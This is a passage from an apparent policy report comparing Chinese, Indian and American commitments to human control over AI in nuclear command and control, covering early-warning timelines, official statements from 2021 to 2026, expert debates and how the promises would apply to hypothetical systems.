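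Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists monitor the silo fields with commercial satellite images and have not found enough evidence to confirm that 100 silos are loaded, though the Pentagon may have intercepts or informants that they lack. Missiles in silos may also have no warheads, as the usual estimate is still that China stores most of its warheads apart from its launchers. Crews have shown that they can launch several missiles quickly, but this does not show what their orders would be after a warning.

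When reporters asked about the silos, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did not comment directly on the details and accused Washington of seeking a "pretext for speeding up the upgrade of US nuclear power", according to The Edge Singapore.

If a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and the alert comes after four, twenty-six minutes remain. Some of that time goes on waiting for radars to confirm the satellites' report, and some on reaching the members of the commission and telling them what the sensors show. After they decide, the order still has to reach the silos, and the missiles have to get clear. If those steps took ten minutes, the leaders would have about a quarter of an hour to decide, and less if the missile came from a submarine nearby.

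Under the older arrangement, China had no such deadline. It could absorb an attack, fit warheads to its surviving missiles and retaliate hours or days later, by which time nuclear explosions on its territory would have removed any doubt that the attack was real. Early warning counterstrike relies on sensor readings instead of that proof, so the quality of the software that interprets those readings matters much more.

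### "Intelligentised" warfare

The PLA calls its adoption of AI "intelligentisation" (智能化). Chinese military thinking treats this as the third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation and "informatisation", which meant linking forces through computer networks. In intelligentised warfare, AI would help forces find targets, choose a course of action and coordinate their weapons faster than the enemy could. The white paper commits China to this programme. Its official English version says that China "advances its military intelligence", which almost certainly refers to intelligentisation, not spying. In the same sentence, China denies being in an AI arms race with anyone.

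No official document openly connects this programme to nuclear command. Saalman found that China's 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only once, in a passage about security at nuclear power plants. The white paper covers nuclear policy and military AI in separate chapters. Outsiders have looked for a connection since at least 2019, when Kania's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* gave what she called an initial assessment of how new technologies might serve Chinese NC3, based on the PLA's strategic aims and current research.

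The case for a connection rests on shared equipment and a shared need for speed. The Rocket Force's nuclear and conventional units draw on the same broad effort to improve sensors, data links and headquarters. Saalman reasons that AI would "ostensibly" help the force sift large amounts of data and pass on timely analysis. Early warning counterstrike would give it a strong reason to try, because confirming a missile's track sooner would leave the commission more time. This is an inference about motive, not evidence that the PLA has installed such a system.

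Chinese military engineers follow AI closely. Saalman describes papers from military and civilian institutes, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, that examine American advances in generative AI, swarms of uncrewed vehicles and "human–machine hybrid intelligence". She expects these American systems to influence what China develops, whether it copies them or tries to counter them.

### What Chinese experts hope for and fear

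Chinese scholars have discussed AI in nuclear command more freely than the government has. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) surveys this writing, and Saalman describes several of the scholars' arguments.

The more optimistic Chinese scholars think AI could reduce mistrust between nuclear rivals. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that rivals who cannot guess each other's intentions would benefit from better reconnaissance, because it would give their leaders more credible information. A government that can see that the other side's missiles are not moving has less reason to fear an attack. They also suggested that AI could help to supervise and verify nuclear facilities during disarmament. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University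 argued in 2022 that AI could make it faster to check arsenals under an arms control agreement, and that more reliable early warning would make misjudgement less likely. Zhang also expected AI to improve NC3 and autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons.

The proposal on verification is the easiest to accept, since an inspector who gets a bad answer from a program can check again. It is also the least useful at present, because there is little to verify. The Pentagon reports that China has "no appetite" for comprehensive arms control talks, or for an agreement with the United States to notify each other of missile launches.

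Lu Chuanying, a former head of a Chinese research centre on the international governance of cyberspace, objects directly to the argument about early warning. Lu wrote in 2025 that AI would make critical facilities "such as nuclear control systems" less transparent, which would complicate decisions and leave people doubting the system's conclusions in an emergency. A warning model might make fewer errors than older software over thousands of tests and still be a poor guide in a real emergency, because nobody could find out in a few minutes why it had raised the alarm, and leaders would have to trust it blindly or ignore it.

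Zhang could reply that people also make mistakes under pressure and that older software has raised false alarms. That is fair when officers have time to consult other sources, but less so as the deadline gets shorter. The counterstrike policy that makes AI attractive therefore also makes AI's opacity more dangerous.

Besides the danger to China's retaliatory forces, Chen and Zhu feared that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI systems. They noted that a defender could protect its missiles by attacking the enemy's sensors or feeding them false data, but recognised that this would also make misjudgement more likely. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes a related concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the boundaries between traditional and modern kinds of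 warfare.

It is hard to judge how much of this reflects official thinking. Saalman warns that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western writing, including statements on the importance of human control, so a Chinese article on the subject may report an American debate more than a Chinese one. But Mokry observes that the government often leaves its concepts vague and gives experts wide latitude to define them. The disagreement among Chinese experts at least suggests that Beijing has not imposed a public line on AI in nuclear command.

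### The promises, 2021 to 2025

The official statements are shorter and more cautious. In December 2021 China submitted its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. The paper said that relevant "weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, but it did not specify which systems were relevant. The ability to suspend a system is also a fairly weak requirement, closer to keeping a human on the loop than in it.

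In October 2023 China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for all uses of the technology. On military AI, it asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. It too did not mention nuclear weapons.

The United States then took up the subject directly with China, and officials of the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. On 16 November 2024, in a step that Saalman traces to those talks, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's own account of the November meeting includes the same commitment, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group.

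China's commitment to Biden was an advance because China had never before tied human control so plainly to nuclear weapons. But it covers only the decision to use them. The Jamestown Foundation points out that a state could bring AI into nuclear command in many ways, from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting, and still keep people in the decision-making process. China could therefore keep its commitment while using an AI model to determine whether an attack was under way.

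China may have preferred this narrower scope. Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse the *Blueprint for Action* from an international summit on military AI in South Korea. The *Blueprint* called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. That broader scope could explain why China didn't endorse it, but so could the setting, since China has generally kept its distance from forums led by Western states and prefers to negotiate in the United Nations.

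China published its white paper a year after the summit with Biden. The passage on military AI gives humans ultimate responsibility and calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", so that none acts without authority. It returns to China's 2021 wording and omits the summit's reference to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A retreat or the usual formula

Saalman describes this as a return to a "broader formulation". She takes it, together with China's rapid advances in AI and nuclear weapons, as a sign that the country's posture is ambiguous and could change. The white paper could easily have repeated the nuclear commitment with a clause in its passage on nuclear command or the one on human control of AI. The November 2024 commitment was also an understanding with a US president who had since left office, and relations with his successor were poor. A government that wanted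 more freedom could stop repeating the commitment without withdrawing it.

The other possibility is that China's drafters used their standard phrase. The best evidence is *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a paper that China sent to the UN in 2025 in reply to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. It calls for humans to control "relevant weapons systems" (相关武器系统), in a list of general principles that begins with prudence and responsibility. The phrase was therefore in use before and after Xi met Biden. The white paper's AI passage also has a different subject. It opens with drone swarms and other "intelligent" weapons in recent wars, and Mokry found that Chinese commentators explained it by pointing to drones, uncrewed boats and commercial satellites.

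The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that China reaffirmed its overall nuclear policy and offered little new explanation of it. This fits the second reading, though it does not directly concern AI.

Comparing the Chinese and English texts does not suggest a retreat either. In the official English, weapons systems are "under human control", while the Chinese quoted by Mokry reads 始终处在人类控制之下, "always under human control". The Chinese is slightly stricter, because "always" seems to exclude a system that people switch on and then leave to itself. Saalman had not seen the term "human primacy" in official English before. On no first use, the Chinese wording in Guo and Yu's report for the newspaper Global Times, *全面阐释政策实践,展现中方坚定决心,中国时隔20年再发军控白皮书*, closely matches the English. The clearest difference is in the phrase used to assign blame.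 Mokry notes that 个别国家 could mean one country or several, while the English "a certain country" can only mean one.

The usual-formula reading is more likely. China has not disowned the 2024 affirmation, and it would be strange for "all relevant weapons systems" to exclude nuclear weapons. But this reading is not very reassuring, because it implies that China has made its nuclear-specific promise only once, jointly and in a single sentence, and that its standing policy contains nothing as definite.

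The white paper also suggests what Chinese officials mean by control. In the AI passage, human control serves "to prevent unauthorized actions". In the nuclear passage, the government promises to prevent "unauthorized or accidental launch". Both passages concern weapons that act without orders from the leadership, a natural worry for a party that insists on its command of the army. Neither addresses the danger that a machine could mislead leaders into authorising a launch.

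### Statements in 2026

Chinese officials spoke about human control of AI several times in 2026, in general terms. A video on China Military Online, the armed forces' news site, is headlined with Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" (*视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下*). The Chinese white paper uses nearly the same words, but Xi applied them to AI as a whole, which is further evidence that they are a stock phrase.

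On 23 September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, addressed a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu urged states to be prudent and responsible with military AI, to avoid strategic misjudgement and arms races, and to ensure that humans always hold the final power of decision (最终决策权). Fu did not single out nuclear weapons, but "final power of decision" is closer to the Biden–Xi affirmation than the white paper's wording was, because it concerns a decision rather than control of a weapon. It still has the same limit, because software can make any number of decisions before the "final" one.

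The NPT Review Conference in the spring would have been the natural place for China to repeat its nuclear promise. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that the conference ended without an agreed outcome document, so there was no common text on AI for China to join. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey of such promises quotes or cites the national reports that the United States, Russia and France prepared for the conference, but its latest entry for China is the white paper of the previous November. Because the survey is a short fact sheet, this omission is weak evidence that China was silent in New York. The most specific Chinese commitment in the survey is still the sentence that Xi agreed with Biden.

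## India: political control of nuclear use, and a first public promise on AI in 2025

India, like China, has stated its position on AI and nuclear weapons in a single sentence, but it has been more open about who may order a nuclear strike. On 4 January 2003 the Cabinet Committee on Security, the small group of ministers that handles defence, agreed to publish an outline of the country's nuclear doctrine and command arrangements. The Prime Minister's Office (2003) released the outline, about a page long, that day. Most outside accounts still rely on it because India has published little since.

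### The doctrine of 2003

India keeps a "credible minimum deterrent" and promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. The promise includes forces anywhere because Pakistan has threatened to use small nuclear weapons early if it is losing a conventional war, perhaps against Indian troops on Pakistani soil. India would treat such an attack as a nuclear first strike, and its retaliation "will be massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage".

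India also promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, except that it keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces. The government did not define "major". It presented massive retaliation for a nuclear attack as certain, but nuclear retaliation for a biological or chemical attack only as an option.

This doctrine creates little need for AI in responding to a nuclear attack. A government that retaliates only after a nuclear weapon has exploded can do without fast warning software, but it needs a command system that survives. *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, an advisory board's 1999 draft published by the Arms Control Association, called for forces and command arrangements that could endure repeated attacks and still deliver a "punishing strike".

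The biological and chemical exception in India's doctrine leaves at least one case in which a nuclear decision would rest on disputed analysis rather than an unmistakable explosion. An outbreak of disease may be natural, and tracing it to a foreign government could take weeks. Ministers would depend on laboratories, intelligence analysts and whatever software those analysts used.

Bharat Karnad, a strategist who helped to draft the 1999 document, doubts that massive retaliation is still the plan. In *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, Karnad (2023) argued that the government had quietly returned to a more flexible strategy of "punitive" retaliation by about 2011 to 2014. He based this on public remarks by Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser. Karnad says Menon also accepted that India might strike first in some situations. No government has announced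 such a change, and in October 2025 India's ambassador for disarmament repeated flatly that India would not use nuclear weapons first. Karnad's reading calls for some caution because he has long wanted a larger arsenal with many low-yield weapons, which a flexible strategy would justify.

If he is right about retaliation, though, India has more use for AI than its published doctrine implies. Planners can prepare massive retaliation years ahead, but for a graduated response they must quickly match targets and yields to the attack that has just happened. Decision-support software is designed for that kind of work.

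### The Nuclear Command Authority

Only civilian political leaders can authorise nuclear retaliation, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, which consists of a Political Council and an Executive Council. The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, provides "inputs for decision making" and carries out the Political Council's orders.

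The Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. Joseph (2003), in *India sets up Strategic Forces Command*, reported that the command would at first answer to the chairman of the committee of the three service chiefs. The armed forces thus help run the arsenal but have no authority to order its use.

The 1999 draft had given the power to release nuclear weapons to the prime minister personally, or to designated successors. The 2003 outline gives it to a council, which looks like a check that an American president does not face. The strength of that check is unclear because the outline names only the council's chair and gives no voting rules. In September 2003 Rediff, an Indian news site, reported on a meeting of the new authority. The ministers for defence, external affairs and finance attended with the national security adviser, and they heard a briefing on Pakistan's decision to redeploy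 its nuclear assets. Officers called the meeting a routine review. In a crisis, a prime minister might consult the same people, or decide alone and have the council agree.

The cabinet committee also approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation "in all eventualities", without describing them. Automatic launch systems tempt states because an enemy's first strike might kill everyone entitled to order a reply. India, at least on paper, has other people ready to take over, which weakens the case for a machine that fires when contact with the capital is lost.

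AI is much more likely to enter nuclear decisions through the Executive Council. In a nuclear crisis, ministers who spend most of their time on other business would depend heavily on the council's advice. If its staff used software to rank intelligence reports or estimate damage, the results could reach the Political Council as ordinary official advice, with nothing to show which parts came from software.

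### Two subjects kept apart

For years Indian officials wrote about military AI and nuclear command separately. A defence ministry task force came closest to linking them in 2018, when it listed nuclear warfare among the fields in which the armed forces might use AI, along with aviation, naval, land, cyber and biological warfare. According to Saalman, it gave no specifics. In July 2022 the Department of Defence Production published a long survey of military AI that covered command systems, surveillance, autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and logistics but did not contain the word "nuclear".

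Saalman writes that she met the same reticence in interviews in 2018, when Indian envoys to the UN refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. Official announcements instead described using drones and other uncrewed systems to catch infiltrators, smugglers and terrorists at the borders with China and Pakistan. Officials did not mention the nuclear context of this work, although both neighbours have nuclear weapons.

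The silence could mean that India had secret plans or that it had hardly any. Indian analysts who follow the subject lean towards the second explanation, which the state of the country's military AI partly supports. Saalman concluded in February 2026 that India's envoys and task forces were reluctant to discuss nuclear applications of AI, "much less commitments", although India had already made a commitment by then.

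### One promise in two wordings

India had made its promise by 15 October 2025, four months before the speech that drew attention to it. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray*, Ray (2025) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the use of AI in nuclear command "raises questions", and that India's position was that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Ray repeated both points six days later in the committee's debate on nuclear weapons. India probably stated its position because the committee was about to vote on a resolution on AI in nuclear command.

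India abstained in that vote. In India's explanation of its votes (2025), its delegation again promised that humans would decide, but left other uses of AI open, saying that AI "could potentially have positive effects in enhancing NC3".

On 24 February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, the foreign ministry's most senior diplomat, repeated the promise at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. The official text of India's statement (2026) introduces the sentence from October with the words "We have clarified that", which refer to the previous autumn.

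Press accounts gave a broader version. News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026), a state radio report, says Misri clarified that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The IANS news agency report *India warns of rising global risks as arms control frameworks weaken* adds the word "firmly". The Arms Control Association presents the radio report's wording as a direct quotation from Misri.

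The official wording is safer to rely on than the radio sentence, which is a paraphrase. The phrase "human control" does not appear in the official text. Ballawar, who used to work with the foreign ministry, also quotes Misri in the official words in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026). Misri could have departed from the script, but there is no sign of this in any account of the speech.

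The press version would cover far more than the official sentence. "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" include raising the alert, moving mobile launchers out of their bases, sending a submarine on patrol and choosing targets. They also include fitting warheads to missiles, which is a serious step for India because it stores most of its warheads separately, and a neighbour could mistake it for preparation to attack. The official sentence covers none of these decisions, so India could let software order its launchers to disperse and still keep its promise, provided that people made the final choice to fire.

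However, the official wording is probably stricter on the act of firing. Indian diplomats use "control" loosely. In its statement on autonomous weapons of 2 September 2025, India said that a proposed requirement for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control did not imply continuous human involvement, and that people should be able to satisfy it "through prior decisions at design, programming, and mission-planning stages". On that reading, a launch system that engineers had programmed years before would arguably be under human control. If such a system fired by itself, it would be much harder to argue that humans had taken the decision to use nuclear weapons.

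India was discussing conventional weapons in September, and nothing suggests that it would interpret the word as broadly for nuclear ones. Still, the press version sounds stronger and covers more decisions, but is somewhat less clear about the most important one. Neither version limits the software that may help prepare the Executive Council's advice.

### The trustworthy AI framework

Indian diplomats usually mention the nuclear promise soon after mentioning domestic guidelines called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. General Anil Chauhan, then the country's senior military officer, and Samir Kamat, head of the state defence research organisation, launched the guidelines on 17 October 2024. According to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024), the aim was to bring trustworthy AI into "critical defence operations". The five principles are reliability and robustness, safety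 and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025), a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an Indian think tank, describes these principles as criteria for judging a system at every stage of its development. Gowri explains that they have little force because India's armed forces rely on internal practice rather than legislation, and a project that ignores the principles faces no statutory penalty.

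Nothing published applies the framework to nuclear command. "Critical defence operations" could include the work of the Strategic Forces Command, and the first three principles would suit a missile-warning system well. Human control is not among the five principles, however, so Ballawar seems too generous in calling the framework an attempt to put human control into practice. A warning system could be reliable, secure and transparent and still send its alerts to top decision-makers without any officer checking them.

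Gowri recommends adopting AI in stages, starting with a human in the loop, moving to a human on the loop as a system becomes more accurate, and taking the human out of the loop once there is enough confidence in it. This is sensible for sorting data or predicting when an aircraft part will fail, and Gowri does not discuss nuclear weapons. But it treats the human as a temporary precaution against immature software. India's nuclear promise sets no point at which the human can be removed, so a command system that followed Gowri's stages all the way to a launch decision would break it.

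### The paper on autonomous weapons

India set out its views on autonomy more fully in May 2025, in a working paper for the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls human judgement and oversight "essential", but allows them to take various forms and come at various stages of a weapon's life. India supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and wants each state to regulate the rest under its own national policies.

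India considers a weapon fully autonomous only if humans are out of the loop throughout the process of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon that found and chose its own target but waited for a person before firing would not qualify. India would also exclude from this definition all uncrewed vehicles, and any weapon already in use with a human in or on the loop.

The paper does not mention nuclear weapons, and its forum deals with conventional ones. Applying its rules to India's nuclear forces would change very little. A missile that flies only on a human order is not fully autonomous as India uses the term, and software that warns of an attack or lists options is not a weapon.

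The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, has suggested closing part of this gap. Its paper *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) recommends that lethal autonomous weapons should not be "a part of any actor's nuclear force". That would exclude, for instance, a self-directed underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, but it would not restrict warning and planning software.

India's language on human oversight has since become a little firmer. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said at UN discussions in Geneva on 15 June 2026 that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human judgement must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". India presented its trustworthy AI framework at a separate event the same day. NDTV's account of the speech contains nothing about nuclear command.

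### Why India promises so little

India's first reason for caution is that it has active border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Its troops clashed with China's in the Galwan valley in 2020, and it fought a four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. A broad promise to renounce AI could stop India from using it to protect communications or sort intelligence while its neighbours did so. This is a fair objection to a broad promise, but not to promising that a person will decide on a launch, since India would gain almost nothing from handing that decision to AI.

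The second reason is firm civilian control, which its defenders present as a safeguard that India already has. Ballawar argues that credible minimum deterrence and no first use both depend on deliberate, politically authorised decisions, so a drift towards automation would undermine the doctrine. This argument is convincing for launching weapons but less so for automated advice, because civilian ministers may be the people least able to tell when a technical assessment is wrong.

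India also insists that governments should not stigmatise AI. It describes itself as a developing country that expects the technology to reduce poverty, and the week before Misri's speech it hosted a summit whose declaration 89 countries and organisations endorsed. The paper of May 2025 explains the objection to stigmatising AI. India wants rules to cover how states use a weapon and what the weapon does, but never the underlying technology, and it wants no restrictions on access for peaceful purposes. It worries that rules written for military AI could limit what Indian companies and ministries can buy.

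That worry makes sense for general controls on chips or models, but a rule on nuclear command seems unlikely to keep AI out of farms or hospitals. India's own promise applies to only one use of AI and does not stigmatise the technology.

India has a separate proposal that might do more to protect human judgement than its sentence on AI. Since 1998 it has sponsored an annual UN resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which calls for steps such as de-alerting, or lowering the readiness of weapons so that they cannot be fired at once. Leaders who cannot launch within minutes have time to question a warning system's output. The resolution's criticism of "hair-trigger" alert applies mainly to other countries, and India has not explicitly linked the proposal to AI.

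### The argument among Indian experts

Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general who once advised the National Security Council on military matters, called for an explicit pledge in May 2023, more than two years before the government gave one. His article in ThePrint was headlined *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons*. According to Karnad, Menon also hoped that India would set an example to other countries.

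Karnad attacked the idea within days. He wrote that AI was still in its formative stage, that even the United States and China did not yet know what it could do for their armed forces, and that India would be "giving up leverage before acquiring it". He saw this as an old Indian habit. In his account, Jawaharlal Nehru's campaign against nuclear testing led to the 1963 treaty that confined tests to underground sites, and by signing it promptly India made its own later weapons programme much more expensive.

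Karnad and Menon were partly arguing about different things. Karnad took Menon to want AI kept out of India's nuclear forces and the systems that support them, but Menon's headline rules out only autonomous launch. Karnad's point about leverage has some force against the wider ban, which would deny India tools it might later want for warning or communications, but very little against the narrower pledge. In 2025 the government took roughly the position in Menon's headline, and by mentioning the "positive effects" of AI it kept the freedom that Karnad wanted to protect.

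Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, take a middle position in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks* (2025). They propose the rule "suggestion, not action", under which AI may offer suggestions to the people who handle nuclear weapons but may never decide for them. They would not apply the rule to conventional war, where they think restraining autonomous systems could make an army lose the initiative. They treat nuclear weapons differently because leaders have shown restraint, with some luck, in many nuclear crises since 1945, and they doubt that a model would do the same.

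They also see no prospect of India automating its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because money is limited, politicians and officers have other priorities, and the country's military AI is at an early stage. Gowri's account of the practical problems supports this. Hardware can be out of date by the time it arrives, defence and intelligence organisations build their AI tools separately, and India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services, which no government would want to use for nuclear command. Patil once worked in the National Security Council Secretariat, which lends the forecast some weight, though it is still an outside judgement about a secret system.

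Patil and Rawat returned to the subject after the UN vote in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). They still found little sign of automation, but warned that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other nuclear states changed their positions. They want the government to make its nuclear command more resilient, so that India could still retaliate after an attack. Much of that work might not need AI, since spare communication links and protected command posts also help a command system survive. But AI that kept messages moving through a damaged network would also help, and India's promise would permit it.

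Patil and Rawat are more immediately concerned about the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. India is combining precision weapons with satellites and airborne sensors that can find and track targets, and they expect the same people and procedures to eventually manage both nuclear and conventional weapons. They recommend extra training and fail-safe measures to prevent mishaps. An officer who has learned in conventional operations to act quickly on a program's suggestions may do the same in a nuclear post, where "suggestion, not action" depends on someone being willing to doubt the suggestion.

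## What each promise of human control covers

India has promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it has promised nothing about the software that helps them decide. China has done much the same. The United States has promised more, but its wording leaves a good deal open to interpretation. What each promise covers depends largely on small differences in wording, such as whether people must "control" a decision, "take" it or merely be "involved" in it.

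### The texts side by side

The newest commitment exists only as one official's description. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC what they had agreed about AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) summarises the agreement as a rule that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's own words, quoted in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), are slightly different. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

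This covers far more than the sentence Xi and Biden agreed on in 2024, since many conventional attacks are major military actions too. But it may require less of the humans, who could be involved in a decision that a machine makes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Details might come later, since Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

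Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's main subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI.

The table compares the current commitments.

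| Text | Systems covered | Stages covered | Form | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national report, May 2026 | Any, with or without AI | Informing, executing and ending; the president decides | Policy statement to a treaty conference | What the person "in the loop" must do; where informing begins |
| US section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | AI that affects nuclear safeguards | Executing | Statement of policy in a federal law | What counts as a "positive" human action |
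| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | None named | Deciding | Joint affirmation | "Human control", and whether leaders can exercise it in advance |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | None named | National policy paper | Which systems are "relevant" |
| Trump–Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | "SI" | Military decisions and "major military actions" | Spoken account by one official | "SI", "involved" and "major" |
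| India, October 2025 and February 2026 | None named | Deciding | Speeches at UN meetings | Whether people can take the decision in advance |

Neither the American promise of May 2026 nor the one Xi agreed with Biden mentions AI, so both also cover a device built from timers and relays. India (2026) mentioned AI in nuclear command just before its promise, but the promise is not limited to AI. Section 1638 and Bessent's account concern only AI, so neither would cover a crude automatic trigger with no trained model in it.

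Even the meaning of NC3 varies between countries. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that in China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure. An agreement about "AI in NC3" might therefore cover less equipment under the Chinese definition than under the American one, even if both governments agreed on what control means.

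Only the American report covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. China's nearest equivalent is its 2021 position paper, which said people should be able to suspend relevant weapon systems at any time.

### The phrase that disappeared in 2026

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the May 2026 report. The report's wording is almost the same as that of the 2022 posture review, except that it omits the phrase "all actions critical to". Both include "in all cases". The report also changes "initiate and terminate" to "initiate or terminate", which makes little difference.

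Because the phrase is missing, the government could claim to be keeping the 2026 promise if a message passed through forty automatic steps and one officer. But it would be breaking the 2022 promise if any of those automatic steps was critical.

Some evidence suggests that the policy has not changed. The Arms Control Association still lists the 2022 joint paper with Britain and France, which has the longer phrase, among American commitments, and France cited that paper again in its report to the 2026 conference. An American official who wanted to rely on the looser wording would have to explain it to both allies. The United States also held a voluntary side event at the conference to discuss its report, where other governments could ask about the wording.

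### The dispute over what control means

Governments have not agreed on which actions humans must control. Su and colleagues find that each country understands human control differently. One may take it to mean a human in the loop, while another may take it to mean a human on the loop.

The Pentagon wrote its definition of "in the loop" for weapons. Under the 2012 version, which the Arms Control Association quotes, a system must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". This makes sense for a launch, but it is hard to apply to informing a president, because a program that interprets radar data does not engage a target. The definition therefore provides no test for informing the president, which is the widest part of the American promise.

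The debate on autonomous conventional weapons offers other tests of human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for significant human control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning selecting and attacking targets. According to Su and colleagues' summary, a 2024 UN report goes further. Operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They should also be able to use their judgement, limit the targets and scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system.

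These tests are awkward to apply to nuclear weapons. A leader can limit the targets and scale of a nuclear strike but cannot interrupt a ballistic missile in flight, so a strict interruption test would rule out most existing arsenals whether or not they used AI. The information test, which requires the leader to know enough about the situation, is more useful. Under that test, a leader who acts on a false warning lacks control even though no machine made the decision. Among the current texts, only the American report clearly covers what the leader is told.

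Some governments do not want a definition of human control. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. This objection is circular, since an agreement could define them. Britain says that human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances, which is reasonable for conventional weapons but gives little guidance for nuclear ones.

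Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons raised a different worry in private meetings, that a focus on human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Such doubts led the United States to drop a sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI when it sought other states' support. The sentence had covered all critical actions, as the 2022 posture review did. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. The concern is understandable from governments that reject any nuclear use, but as a result, a text meant for many countries lost the broader wording.

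### Five hypothetical systems

The table shows how the promises would apply to five hypothetical systems. For China, it uses the 2024 affirmation and the white paper because the Shenzhen understanding is still too vague to apply with confidence.

| System | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifies a missile warning | Allowed with a human check | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI ranks strike options | Allowed with a human check; open whether the president's own reading is enough | Allowed | Allowed |
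| AI prepares and routes an authorised order | Allowed if people carry out the order; open whether a person must approve the route | Allowed | Allowed |
| A system set in advance retaliates if leaders are killed | Forbidden | Open, but probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| A person launches an AI-guided, dual-capable missile | Allowed, unless a nuclear-armed missile can choose its own target | Launch allowed; later changes of target left open | Allowed |

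**Classifying a warning.** Suppose a model compares a rocket's heat with records of earlier launches and labels it a probable attack. In the United States that label would inform the president, so a person has to be in the loop before it reaches him or her. American warning software already raises alerts automatically, so officials presumably think some automatic steps are compatible with the promise. They probably count the officers who assess an alert before the president hears of it as the people in the loop. Section 1638's requirement for human action does not apply, because nobody is yet executing a decision. The Chinese and Indian promises would allow the label to go straight to the leaders, as long as people then decided what to do. China's white paper would change this only if a radar or satellite counted as a "relevant" weapons system.

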